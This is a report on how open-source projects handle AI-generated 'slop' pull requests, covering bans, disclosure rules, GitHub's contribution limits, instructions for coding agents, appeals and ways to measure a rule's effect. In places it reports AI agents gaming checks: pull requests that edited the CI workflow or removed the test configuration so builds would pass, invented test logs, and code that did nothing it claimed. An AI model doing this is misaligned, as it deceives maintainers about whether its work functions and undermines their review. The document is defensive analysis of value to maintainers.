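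| Ban or block the user | 39 | 20.8% | Whether the person keeps sending poor work, or broke the AI rule |
| Forbid autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% | Whether a person is in charge |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | 4.8% | The account's history |
| Require approval beforehand | 6 | 3.2% | Whether a maintainer agreed to the change |
| Add instructions for agents | 4 | 2.1% | Nothing |
| Label the pull request | 4 | 2.1% | Whether it looks automated |
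| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | 1.6% | How many the person has open |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | 1.6% | Whether the person is a collaborator |
| Denounce the user publicly | 3 | 1.6% | Whether the person sent AI slop |

The percentages are shares of countermeasures, not of projects. The countermeasures are what maintainers say they may do, which could differ from what they actually do.

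The wording of a rule for closing contributions determines how much a maintainer has to know. The developers of rqlite, a database, may close anything that "appears to be 'AI slop'" without comment. Apache Flink, a stream-processing system, has a similar rule but lists signs that a reviewer can point to, including "tests that do not exercise the change". A reviewer can check whether a test runs the changed code, so a contributor has less room to dispute that than a judgment that the patch looks AI-written.

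### GitHub's controls on pull requests

The controls GitHub introduced in 2026 work without anyone reading the code. In February, GitHub let maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who have write access to the repository. According to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026), turning them off also hides existing pull requests, while the collaborators-only setting leaves them visible and open to comments.

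Some projects have stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders, at least for a time. PocketBase, a back end for small applications, accepts them only from existing collaborators because of what its developers call "recent LLM spam". Outsiders can open an issue with a link to their own copy of the code. The drawing tool tldraw also stopped taking outside pull requests. Yang and colleagues quote its developers as saying the change was temporary "until GitHub provides better tools".

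On 17 June, GitHub introduced a milder control, a cap on how many pull requests each outsider may have open in a repository at once (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. GitHub also let administrators apply one cap to all of an organisation's repositories (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). On 28 October, it added automatic exemptions for accounts above a chosen age or with a chosen number of merged pull requests in the repository (*Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*).

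GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* argues that people who can have only a few pull requests open must decide which ones deserve a review. An agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit, so maintainers don't have to identify them. A maintainer of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, says that the cap "helped us want to review pull requests again". However, GitHub chose that testimonial for its own announcement and gives no before-and-after figures.

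Data from Raskin and colleagues suggest that a cap on open pull requests would have a limited effect on slop. Most of the 1,074 people in their sample opened only one flagged pull request. About a third of the flagged pull requests were someone's second or later flagged one in the same repository. Even a cap of one would have stopped only some of these, because maintainers usually closed the earlier pull request within hours, freeing the person to open another.

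A cap on each user's open pull requests is better protection against a flood from one account. The developers of GRASS, a geographic information system, use one for this purpose. Choinière (2026) explains in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* that the project's limit is 20, which is high enough not to bother regular contributors. Choinière left the exemption list empty in case somebody hijacked a trusted account. A cap in one repository doesn't stop someone from sending one pull request to each of several hundred projects, but GitHub is exploring controls for that.

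Maintainers can restrict bug reports too. Since 29 June, GitHub has let them allow only collaborators to open issues (*Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026). In a column on tighter limits, Chiang objects that issues are the main way for people who don't write code to report problems. Most projects would probably lose too much by using this setting, since a user who finds a serious bug may have no other reason to contact the developers.

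### Limits on newcomers and approval in advance

In June the Godot Foundation announced that people with three or fewer merged pull requests may not add features or substantially reorganise code without a maintainer's explicit permission. They are supposed to start with bug fixes and documentation, and get to know the maintainers that way. Maintainers can check the number of merged pull requests in seconds and never have to ask about AI, although they still have to judge what counts as substantial reorganisation.

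Small fixes are also the easiest work to hand to a model. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes how someone can ask Claude to find interesting projects, look for problems and open pull requests, all without using the software. A person who did this could pass Godot's threshold with four trivial fixes. But a reviewer would at least have accepted four of their changes, which is not true of a new account.

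Some limits on newcomers do depend on authorship. The maintainers of Mypy, a type checker for Python, turn away a newcomer's work if a model produced most of it and the person added little, so they have to judge how much each contributed. Godot's limit is easier to apply, but it also restricts skilled newcomers who write everything by hand.

Other projects require approval for the change itself. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, requires it for significant changes because people had sent AI-written pull requests of a thousand lines for features nobody had requested. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, requires every pull request to have "an associated actionable Issue". A maintainer can then reject unwanted work without reviewing the code or arguing about its quality.

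A maintainer's approval of an issue matters more than a pull request's link to it. GitHub has considered letting projects require a linked issue before anyone can open a pull request, but 66.6% of the slop pull requests in the study already had one. Some of those issues belonged to another contributor, or the developers were still debating what to do about them. Maintainers can make the rule a better filter by marking the issues that are ready for work and assigning each one to a person.

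Advance approval moves some of the work earlier, since somebody has to read the proposals. It also discourages people who fix a bug they run into and then move on. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions can most burden first-time contributors acting in good faith, which is why the company made its controls optional.

### Asking for evidence and explanations

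Some projects make contributors show that a change works. Kornia's maintainers require every functional change to the computer-vision library to come with part of the local test log and a reference to an existing library that reviewers can compare the change with. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, uses a bot to close pull requests that lack proof of testing. One of the bot's messages is a request for a screenshot or video from contributors who are human and have tested the change.

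A model can invent a test log, so evidence is most useful if the maintainer can reproduce it. At curl, a pull request has to pass about 200 automated jobs before anyone reviews it, and curl's author says pull requests have not been a problem there. The project's trouble was with vulnerability reports, which people had to investigate by hand. The share of its bug bounty reports that turned out to be real fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% starting in 2025. The project ended the payments, which removed a reason to invent reports without requiring developers to identify the AI-written ones.

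Few projects have 200 automated jobs, and passing them doesn't prove that a change is useful. A developer of the security-testing tool Metasploit said some submissions contained neat, well-formatted AI-assisted code that did "nothing it said it did". Contributors or their agents can also tamper with the checks. Raskin and colleagues found one pull request to Transformers that edited the automated workflow and another to the monitoring tool Uptime Kuma that removed the test configuration so the build would pass. Maintainers should therefore run the project's own copy of the tests and treat any change to the test setup as a separate request.

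Questions can reveal whether the contributor understands the change, but they take more time than an automated test. The maintainers of typescript-eslint, which checks TypeScript code, don't want reviews to become "effectively babysitting someone's Claude instance". A question that requires running the program is harder to hand to a chatbot than a general request to explain the code. An agent with access to the program may still be able to answer it, so a good answer shows that the behaviour was checked, but not necessarily by the contributor.

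### Instructions for agents

A few projects put rules where coding agents will read them. llama.cpp's contribution guide tells autonomous agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. DSPy, a framework for building software around language models, more gently instructs agents not to open pull requests and to tell their users to submit the work personally.

These instructions take almost no effort to add, don't require maintainers to recognise an agent, and can work before anyone has to review a contribution. But as Yang and colleagues point out, they depend on agents reading and following them, and maintainers have to keep them consistent with the rules for people. If an agent doesn't comply, maintainers can't tell whether it ignored the file or never found it.

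The maintainers of Vitest, a JavaScript testing tool, add a second step. If a pull request or issue seems entirely automated, they label it "maybe automated", and it closes after three days unless a real person responds. This gives anyone they have misjudged time to correct the mistake, though an agent might also reply convincingly.

The Requests developers avoid part of the problem by permanently banning accounts that act like bots, for example by sending pull requests en masse, "whether they belong to a human or not". Maintainers can identify this behaviour by counting pull requests, without determining whether a human or a bot sent them.

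### Acting on suspicion

The remaining measures depend on what maintainers believe about who wrote the code. Under Deno's rule, maintainers reject work if they suspect undisclosed AI use. The effect is fairly limited, since the contributor loses one pull request and can try again.

A ban from the project is a much harsher penalty. The developers of OBS Studio, a program for recording and streaming video, say they may ban people for poor submissions "determined to have been generated by" AI or created with its help. They don't say how they determine this. The maintainers of Oxc, a set of JavaScript tools, instead ban contributors who repeatedly send low-quality work. They use the word "slop", but they can cite the rejected pull requests as evidence without proving that a model wrote them.

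Ghostty's developers go furthest, adding people who send bad contributions that are "clearly AI" to a public denouncement list, which blocks all their future contributions. Other projects may use the list, so one mistake could shut a person out of projects whose maintainers have never seen the disputed code.

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, also wrote Vouch, a system in which people can take part only after a trusted maintainer vouches for them. Maintainers vouch for people based on what they know about them. Denouncing a stranger requires more certainty, because a wrong entry does public harm, whereas someone still waiting to be vouched for has not been accused of anything. Vouching does put capable newcomers who know nobody at a disadvantage, because they have to get a maintainer's attention first.

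### One suspicious pull request under three rules

Suppose a newcomer sends an 80-line fix for a program that crashes when it opens an empty file. The description is long, polished and full of bullet points, and it doesn't mention AI. The code looks plausible. The reviewer removes the fix and the new test still passes, so the test doesn't check for the crash.

To enforce a ban, the maintainer has to establish that a model wrote some of the code. A polished description and a useless test are weak evidence of that, so without a visible trace of AI use, the maintainer can only ask the contributor.

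To enforce a disclosure rule, the maintainer has to establish that the contributor used AI in a way the rule covers and didn't say so. Before punishing anyone, the maintainer should also find out whether the contributor knew about the rule. Someone who forgot to disclose can add the missing information.

Under an accountability rule, the maintainer has to find out whether the contributor has checked the change and can answer for it. The test that passes without the fix is already a reason for doubt. The maintainer can ask the contributor why it does, and what the program should do with a file that contains only a blank line.

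| The contributor's reply | Ban | Disclosure rule | Accountability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A model wrote the fix and the test" | Close the pull request | Ask for a corrected description, then continue the review | Ask for an explanation and a working test |
| "I didn't use AI" | Accept the answer, or close on suspicion | Accept the answer, or close on suspicion | Ask for an explanation and a working test |
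| No reply | Close it as abandoned | Close it as abandoned | Close it as abandoned |

Only the accountability rule leads to the same next step whether or not the contributor admits using AI. But it may also lead to the longest review, because the maintainer has to assess the new test and the explanation, whereas under a ban an admission ends the review at once.

All three projects could close the pull request immediately because of the test. The choice of rule matters more if the contributor comes back with a fix that works. A project with a ban would still have to refuse that fix if its maintainers knew a model had written it.

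### Wrongful accusations and appeals

Detectors flag some human-written code as AI-written, and maintainers judging by eye will make similar mistakes. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the work in their sample may have come from inexperienced people who used no AI.

Contributors protested in only 4.1% of the cases, or about 73 pull requests. Some denied having used AI, while others questioned the decision, asked maintainers to reopen the pull request or insulted them. The figure can't serve as an error rate, because people who did use AI may protest, while a newcomer who didn't may decide that the project is unfriendly and leave silently. A decision is also hard to contest if the maintainer has given no reason.

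Nobody can prove that they didn't use a chatbot. An appeal is more useful if it concerns something the contributor can show, such as a failing test that now passes. For the invented pull request, the maintainer could write:

> I'm closing this because the new test passes even without the fix. I'll look again if you add a test that fails on the current code and post the output. I haven't drawn any conclusion about whether you used AI.

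This takes a minute to write and gives an honest beginner something to do. A project that receives hundreds of such pull requests could have a bot post a similar message. Electron, a framework for desktop applications, already has a bot that invites people to resubmit if they think it closed their pull request in error. If the same bot will assess the new submission, the project should explain in the message what has to change.

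Bans and denouncements need a stronger process. A second maintainer should review the evidence before a ban takes effect, and the project should tell the contributor what the evidence is and whom to contact. Zig directs complaints to two named people and forbids public accusations, so a mistake does less damage to someone's reputation. When maintainers instead rename a pull request "slop", the word is attached to an identifiable person, sometimes for years.

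One of GitHub's new tools could make appeals harder. Administrators can archive a pull request, which closes it, locks the discussion and hides it from everyone else. According to GitHub's *Repository admins can archive pull requests* (2026), non-administrators who visit its address get an error page. Archiving works well for advertising and abuse, and administrators keep a record. It is a poor choice for a disputed accusation, because the contributor can no longer read the maintainer's reasons or reply to them in the pull request.

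### Whether an unenforceable ban is useless

Critics of bans argue that a rule nobody can check is pointless, and Bevy's maintainers dropped their ban for much the same reason.

Supporters reply that a ban deters honest people from submitting AI-written code. The slop study offers some support for this. Contributors disclosed AI use at the outset in about 247 cases (14%), and many of them would probably respect a clear ban if they saw it in time. No disclosure appeared in 84.5% of the pull requests, even after discussion, but not all of these contributors were being dishonest, since many projects don't ask. The share that a ban could deter is therefore unknown, and may be well above 14%.

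A rule can deter only people who have read it. Some of the pull requests in the study broke existing AI policies, including Click's ban. A notice in the pull request form will reach more contributors than a paragraph in a long guide, and an agent may need the same notice in its instruction file.

The second reply is that a ban settles whether AI-written code is acceptable before review, so maintainers don't have to debate it with every contributor. Yang and colleagues see this as the main benefit of a ban. A maintainer can tell someone who admits using AI that the project doesn't accept such code, without looking for a fault in the patch. This is also less personal than telling them that their work isn't worth a reviewer's time.

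A project can close pull requests quickly without banning AI-written code. Rqlite's maintainers can close apparent slop without comment. According to Hora and colleagues, the Rust compiler team has moved to let reviewers reject burdensome pull requests outright. Such a rule also covers bad patches written by people. Maintainers don't have to defend a claim about who wrote a patch, as they might under a ban if the contributor denied using AI.

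A ban lets maintainers refuse a working, well-tested patch because a model wrote it, which no rule about quality allows. They may have reason to do this if they worry about copyright or want to train newcomers. But they are least likely to notice anything suspicious in a good patch, so they depend almost entirely on the contributor telling the truth. A ban can still be worthwhile if the project benefits from receiving less AI code and can tolerate some getting through. It is a bad choice for a project that needs to be certain it has none, because no form of enforcement can provide that certainty.

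Maintainers who prohibit AI-written code can reserve the right to close any pull request they believe contains it, but ban people only for an admitted or documented violation, or for repeated bad work. Some innocent contributors will still have a pull request closed, but they can send another one.

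## Judging whether a rule works, and revising it

Maintainers can't count the people who secretly break a rule on AI code. They can still find out whether the rule helps the project, but only if they start collecting data before they adopt it.

### What to measure

Robles and German offer their framework for AI policies as a design aid. A community first identifies the problems AI causes in its project, then chooses mechanisms to deal with them. Those problems also determine what to measure. If reviewers were overloaded, the maintainer should record the hours they spend reviewing, but if untested changes kept breaking features, the number of reverts matters more.

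| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Reviewers note their minutes for two weeks each quarter, including time spent on pull requests they close | It also falls if reviewers read less carefully |
| Share merged | Pull requests merged within 60 days, with newcomers counted separately | It can rise while the number of good patches falls |
| Later reverts | Merged changes that someone reverts or repairs within 90 days | Someone has to notice the fault |
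| Disclosure | Pull requests that mention AI use in the required place | It leaves out hidden use |
| Returning newcomers | First-time contributors who open a second pull request within six months | The result comes late |

The periods are suggestions, but they must be the same before and after the rule. A project can recover most of these figures later from its history, but not review time, because GitHub doesn't record how long anyone spent reading.

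No single measure is enough to judge whether a rule works. Suppose newcomers send 100 pull requests a quarter and maintainers merge 40. After a ban, newcomers send 60 and maintainers merge 30. The share merged rises from 40% to 50%, but the project gets ten fewer good patches a quarter. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how many hours it saves reviewers.

Merge speed is an especially poor measure by itself. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that maintainers merged pull requests co-authored by AI significantly faster than human-written ones, with minimal feedback, although more than two-thirds of the AI co-authored requests came from people with no prior ownership of the project's code. Faster merging could mean that the patches were good or that nobody examined them closely. Counting later reverts would help distinguish between these explanations.

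Whether newcomers return matters most to a project like Zig, and it is the hardest outcome to measure. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* that a project can look stable while it loses its future contributors, because people take a long time to become regulars. The number of newcomers is also small. If each of 20 newcomers has a 20% chance of returning, four would return on average, but any number from one to seven would be unremarkable. A maintainer who saw two return before a rule and five after it would have learned almost nothing about whether the rule worked.

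None of these measures can tell a project whether a copyright ban is working, since a copied passage may go unnoticed for years.

### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Maintainers tend to write rules when they are overwhelmed, and an unusually bad month is often followed by a better one whatever they do. Raskin and colleagues counted the pull requests marked as slop across all their repositories by the month they were opened, and found 13 in September 2025, 50 in October, and an average of 18 a month in November and December. A project with the same pattern that adopted a rule at the end of October would have seen slop fall by almost two-thirds, even if the rule had no effect. If it had waited until the end of January 2026, it would have seen slop rise more than fivefold by May and might have concluded that the rule had failed.

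Disclosure can multiply after a project introduces a disclosure rule even if the rule has no effect, because disclosure has been rising anyway. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 GitHub repositories behind widely used software packages. The share of commits with an explicit sign of AI use rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

Maintainers also have to keep the definition of disclosure fixed. For the first half of 2026, the same analysis found a disclosure rate of 4.13% using four kinds of signal. A RedMonk analysis of fifteen large projects, which looked for only two kinds, found less than 1%. The difference in projects may also have affected the rates, but a maintainer who starts looking for more kinds of signal halfway through will probably record an increase even if contributors disclose no more often than before.

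AI tools keep changing while a rule is in force. A better model can raise the share of patches that pass review, and a new agent that signs its commits by default can increase disclosure. A project that adopted an AI rule and GitHub's cap on open pull requests in the same month can't separate their effects.

A fairer method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in the project with the change in similar projects that have no rule. In an invented example, a project's review time falls from 60 hours a month to 45 after it adopts a rule, while similar projects go from 60 to 50. If the project would have followed the same trend without the rule, 10 of the 15 hours would have been saved anyway, and the rule saved the other 5.

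Even this comparison can exaggerate the effect, because people deterred by one project's rule may send their patches to other projects. If those patches added 3 hours a month to the other projects' review time, that time would otherwise have fallen to 47 hours, and the rule saved only 2 hours. An organisation with many similar repositories could choose half of them at random to adopt the rule three months early. That would remove the problem of projects adopting rules during a surge, though contributors could still move between repositories.

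### What researchers have measured

The closest evidence on the effects of rules comes from Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich's *Making AI Visible, Not Vanished* (2026), which analysed 385 policies. According to Hora and colleagues, the paper associates adopting a policy with more disclosure, more engagement by maintainers and richer interactions during review. That summary doesn't give the size of these associations or the comparison behind them, so it isn't enough to show that the policies caused the changes.

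The results also don't establish that policies save work. The increase in disclosure is the least surprising result, since many policies require it and it was already rising. Greater engagement and richer reviews could mean that maintainers were teaching contributors more, or that they had to ask more questions about code the contributors didn't understand. A project that adopted a rule because its reviewers were exhausted would want to know how many hours those conversations took.

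Afroz and colleagues instead studied how contributions changed as AI tools spread. They collected about 1.2 million pull requests and 820,000 issues from 294 popular repositories, covering 2023 to 2025. They fitted a statistical model called a Bayesian structural time series to the usual level and variation of the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024. They then used it to estimate, with a range of uncertainty, what 2025 would have looked like if the earlier pattern had continued. The table shows how far the actual figures differed from that estimate.

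| Contributors | Number of pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| All | +6.80% | −1.06% |
| Those who contributed more than once | +6.91% | −3.45% |
| Those who contributed only once | +5.84% | −18.18% |

For one-time contributors, the share merged fell by about nine percentage points, from roughly half to two-fifths. The overall fall is smaller than the fall in either group, but the researchers projected each series separately, so the percentages need not be consistent with each other. Small differences between them don't deserve much weight.

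The increase was about 520 extra pull requests a week, and repeat contributors opened about 497 of them, so limits on newcomers would not have prevented most of it. Large projects also dominate the total. Kibana, a tool for exploring data, went from an average of 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That rise equals about a third of the extra volume, although the model would have predicted some of it.

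To check the method, Afroz and colleagues pretended that the change had begun in January 2024. They found no significant false effect on pull requests, but they did find one on issues, so the reported 8% fall in the number of issues in 2025 is doubtful.

This study measures the pressure on projects, not the effect of their rules. It did not separate projects with an AI rule from those without one, and its data end in December 2025, before most of the rules existed. The researchers also did not observe who used AI, and they acknowledge that GitHub's growth or other changes in 2025 could have contributed to the results. The results are still a useful baseline. If a popular project's merge rate for one-time contributors fell by about a fifth in 2025, that matched the general pattern, and the project's own policy may have had little to do with it.

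Afroz and colleagues also asked 229 open-source practitioners which measures they were likely to adopt. Tighter automated checks had the most support (73%), followed by closing submissions with obvious warning signs (71%), making contributors show that they understand their work (67%) and requiring disclosure (63%). Only 39% favoured verifying people's identity or having trusted members endorse them. The survey did not test whether these measures work. The researchers note that the two most popular ones also require few resources, and worry that relying on them could gradually close projects to newcomers.

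No study appears to compare the effects of bans with those of disclosure rules. Hora and colleagues leave open whether countermeasures reduce poor contributions without driving away legitimate contributors. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), which compares the policies of six organisations, proposes an experiment in which autonomous agents would send contributions to test repositories with rules of varying strength. Researchers would measure misbehaviour, maintainers' time and the quality of the contributions. This could show whether agents obey a written rule, but not whether a ban deters honest people or whether newcomers come back, because the contributors would not be people.

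### How projects revise their rules

Without such evidence, maintainers have been revising their rules by trial and error. Nearly all of the 92 dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues traced were new, but 51% had already changed at least once. The median length of the revised files rose from 45 lines to 50.

The researchers found 31 commit messages that clearly explained a change:

| Purpose | Commits | Example |
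|---|---|---|
| Improve quality controls | 8 | Require proof that AI-assisted changes work |
| Improve disclosure rules | 7 | Require people to name their AI tools in issues |
| Make humans accountable | 5 | Require a human to do the communicating |
| Make the policy easier to find | 5 | Move it to a file of its own |
| Restrict AI use | 3 | Forbid agents from interacting with the repository |
| Widen the scope | 3 | Cover documentation |

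Most of these changes tighten or clarify a rule, but the reasons for most revisions are unknown. The 92 files had 196 commits, of which 92 presumably created the files and 104 revised them. The 31 explained commits account for at most 30% of the revisions, because a few seem to have introduced a policy rather than revised one. In the 31 messages, as Hora and colleagues list them, no one mentions a measured result.

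Two of the three restrictions have the same message and bar AI from issues labelled as both easy and supplied with instructions. Such issues are often meant for beginners, so these restrictions can protect newcomers' learning without banning AI from the rest of the project.

Maintainers should check whether people have seen a rule before making it stricter, because a harsher penalty won't deter people who don't know the rule exists. At Bevy, an AI-assisted pull request got through after the developers had adopted their policy. They realised they weren't telling newcomers about the policy clearly enough, so they linked to it from the contribution guide and the message that welcomes new contributors.

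Other projects have tightened their rules in stages. According to *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*, Ghostty's developers began requiring disclosure in August 2025 and replaced it with a separate, stricter policy five months later. Linux kernel developers loosened their rules when they stopped asking contributors to name the model they had used.

*Regulating the Machine Contributor* recommends that researchers re-examine the six organisations' policies every six months. Six months would also suit maintainers reviewing their own policy, since it is long enough to see whether some newcomers return. A policy that states its review date and the problem it was meant to solve would help later maintainers decide whether they still need it.

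### NetBox and Meilisearch

NetBox, which organisations use to document their computer networks, moved towards accepting AI code. In April 2026, its contribution guide warned that "Any contributions which include solely AI-generated content will be rejected" and required a human to submit every pull request. Hora and colleagues cite a later commit that removed the ban on AI-generated pull requests and added guidance for coding agents to AGENTS.md.

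The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rule covered only work that came entirely from AI. A contributor who had rewritten part of a model's patch could already submit it. NetBox also had other protections: contributors needed a maintainer to assign them an issue before sending a pull request, could have only three pull requests open at once, and had to pass the tests. The maintainers had introduced the limit of three in the same earlier revision of the guide that clarified the AI rule. None of these protections requires anyone to recognise AI code, so a project that has them gives up less by dropping a prohibition.

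Meilisearch's developers moved in the opposite direction between August and November, from requiring disclosure to refusing AI content from outsiders. In May, the *Contributing* guide for Meilisearch's JavaScript client had let contributors disclose AI use in a short note, such as one saying they had used Copilot for autocompletion. The developers also asked contributors to identify and check the parts AI had helped with.

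The refusal in the search engine's main guide, as quoted in Open Source Says No, covers code, tests, documentation, descriptions and comments, but includes no reason for the change. The developers may have found that disclosure didn't reduce their workload, or they may have wanted to spend less time on outside contributions in general.

The new wording applies only to outsiders, so Meilisearch's own developers can presumably still use AI. This exemption makes more sense if the aim is to save review time, since the team knows its own members and can ask them to fix their mistakes. It would be hard to justify if the concern were copyright, because a model can copy licensed code for an employee as easily as for a stranger.

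Neither case shows which rule works better. To learn from the changes, NetBox's maintainers would need to know whether reverts rose after they dropped the ban, and Meilisearch's maintainers would need to know how many good outside contributors they lost.

### Whether better models weaken the case for a ban

The quality argument for banning AI code depends on how often that code is bad, which can change with every new model. If AI-assisted patches come to need no more corrections than other patches, a project that banned AI because of broken code loses its main reason for the ban.

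Reviewers' workload can grow even as AI-assisted patches get better. Suppose a project receives 100 AI-assisted pull requests a month, of which 20 are good. A year later the models have improved and it receives 300 a month, of which 180 are good. The share of bad ones has halved, from 80% to 40%, but their number has risen from 80 to 120, and reviewers have three times as many pull requests to read. A limit on open pull requests would address the volume more directly than a ban on AI.

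The copyright argument depends much less on quality. A better model may copy less often, but reviewers still can't tell from working code where it came from. The Apache Software Foundation, in its advice on instruction files for agents, leaves it to people to decide whether a tool's terms grant rights in its output and whether the output contains other people's material. The foundation warns that an agent that writes "no third party material" in a commit message "has not checked anything". A court ruling or a model with fully documented training data would do more to settle these questions than a model that writes better code. QEMU's developers relaxed their ban without either, after Bonzini argued that the legal risk no longer seemed high.

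Better models could even strengthen the argument about newcomers, because reviewers can learn less from a more polished patch about what the newcomer needs to learn. One mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues used to see from a patch what had confused its author and which design decisions had been difficult, but found that a model now hides those difficulties.

Discussions at LLVM, the compiler toolkit, suggest that such concerns can outlast a particular generation of tools. *Negotiating AI in Open Source Software Communities* (Savva, 2026) analysed 195 replies in four threads about LLVM's AI policy, posted between May 2024 and February 2026. Four concerns persisted: whether contributors understood their code, who was accountable, how to protect reviewers, and whether people disclosed their use of AI. The replies show what participants cared about, but not whether newcomers who used AI learned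 less.

A project with a disclosure rule could start by comparing how many newcomers return among those who disclosed AI use and those who did not. Some in the second group would have hidden their AI use, which would blur the difference. A project with a ban can't make this rough comparison, because it turns away the people it would need to observe. Its maintainers would have to rely on results from similar projects or admit some AI users for a trial period.
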